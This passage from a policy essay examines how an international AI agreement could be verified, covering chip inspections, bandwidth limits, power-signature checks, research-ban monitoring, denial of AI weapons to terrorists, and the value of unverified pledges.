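Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one, which the draft allows. Most of the tools for this are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how soon several could be ready, and the draft agreement adds a later estimate for controls inside the chips:

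| Tool | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Count chips and make sure none leave | Available now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Let each group run models but not join a larger training run | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Show whether the owner described the work honestly | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
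| A secure processor beside each chip | Compare the chip's memory with the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Controls inside the chip | Report its location or refuse forbidden work | Two to five years for versions that could resist a state |

Inspectors are useful from the first day, but they cannot tell what a rack of servers is computing by looking at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

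Slow connections between groups of chips would hinder training much more than answering users' questions, because training sends far more data. Suppose a group of 128 chips answers questions and produces 100,000 word fragments a second. At four bytes each, the text comes to less than half a megabyte a second. If the same group joined other groups in training a model with a trillion weights, it might have to send a two-byte correction for every weight after each step, or two terabytes in total. Sending that much data at one megabyte a second would take 23 days, and training takes many thousands of steps.

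Engineers are learning to train with much less communication, which would weaken this method. It also doesn't cover training inside a single group. By the draft's figures, 128 H100s could reach the prohibited level in about three months without outside help, so the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need a second kind of check.

Two papers look for evidence outside the chip's own software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 to check what the chip is doing. Its recordings include some in which the chip did some training while supposedly serving users. Scher and Thiergart had doubted that power readings could catch a well-funded state, because it could make its cheating resemble ordinary work. Tests on one type of chip cannot settle whether they were right. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O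 Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the owner's account without needing a processor that both sides trust.

Inspections would put considerable secrets at risk. Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to show its code and all its training data to the agreement's technical staff. Inspectors could not take away any storage devices, but they could remember what they had read. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence data centres. Governments would insist on this, although rivals have most reason to suspect those sites.

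One rule in the draft makes up for some of these weaknesses by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify. It is easier to check that a chip is off than to check what it is computing. The rule would give owners a strong reason to cooperate, but it would be very expensive if the better tools arrived late.

The ban on research is the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice if some disappeared into a secret project. Scher called the plan for checking the ban a "kitchen sink approach" and warned that checking would get harder once AI did the research. AI now does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so inspectors would also have to check what existing models are working on, which slow connections between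 chips would not reveal.

### Denying AI weapons to terrorists

Under a rule against arming terrorists, a government has to show that it controls what other people do. An inspector would look at its laws, export licences, cloud companies' customer records and laboratory security. All of these could be in order while a group trained an open model on rented computers in another country. A government that secretly supported an armed group could also keep otherwise complete records that omitted the group.

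Inspection would reveal who rents computing power and what they use it for, information that companies regard as confidential. A report on a laboratory's security would also help anyone trying to break in, so inspectors would have to protect it almost as carefully as the AI model itself.

Some of Scher and colleagues' methods work better against private groups than against states. Police can pose as sellers of smuggled chips or watch the repair shops that old chips pass through. Manufacturers could add location tracking to the security updates for existing chips. A state could defeat the tracking, and any owner could decline the update, but many small groups might not bother to do either. These methods would find people who were collecting chips, but not someone who had copied a model onto a portable drive or adapted a hobby drone.

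### Starting with pledges that need little checking

Supporters of optional arrangements can reply that states need not solve these problems before they begin. History offers some support for this view. CNAS lists several agreements without formal verification, including the 1925 protocol against using poison gas. During the Second World War, Germany did not use gas against powers that could retaliate with gas. A gas attack on an army is hard to conceal, so each side could expect to detect a violation and could then retaliate.

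That reasoning works for a rule on how uncrewed ships behave, because a breach is visible. It works moderately well for a rule on nuclear launch, because a state that cheated would gain little. It fails for rules on autonomous drones and large training runs, because a state that cheated could gain a great deal before anyone noticed.

Critics answer that unchecked pledges create suspicion. Scher and colleagues predict that if governments handed over chips voluntarily, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. Similar suspicion arose over biological weapons. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own until a visit to American sites in 1991 convinced him otherwise. Both countries had by then belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention for sixteen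 years.

The example does not show that the convention caused the suspicion, which would probably have existed without it. An unchecked pledge is most dangerous when it requires a state to give up something it needs, because the state may disarm while its rival does not, or secretly keep the weapon in case its rival does the same. A promise on nuclear launch requires much less, so governments can reasonably start with that promise.

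Each kind of commitment would need something different before a cautious rival could rely on it:

| Commitment | What a rival would need | Whether states could provide it now |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | A published rule on who may order a launch, exercises that foreigners can watch, and a working hotline | Yes, but it would not cover AI in early warning |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Limits on visible features such as size and number, or constant monitoring of software | Only limits on visible features, at a high military cost |
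| Limits on large-scale training | A full count of chips, permanent inspectors, challenge inspections that the suspect cannot veto, and a reliable check on use | Inspectors could start at once, but reliable checks on use would take years |
| Denial to terrorists | Evidence that other states enforce their laws and guard their models, and shared intelligence on smuggling | Partly, but not for models that anyone can download |

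Governments can develop the missing verification tools before they agree on a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing some of them on chips that American companies sell abroad under licence. An auditor could direct a live video tour of the buyer's data centre, choosing where the camera pointed, to confirm that the chips were where the seller said. The tour would give both governments practice at a small part of what an agreement on AI training would require, though it would not enforce anything.
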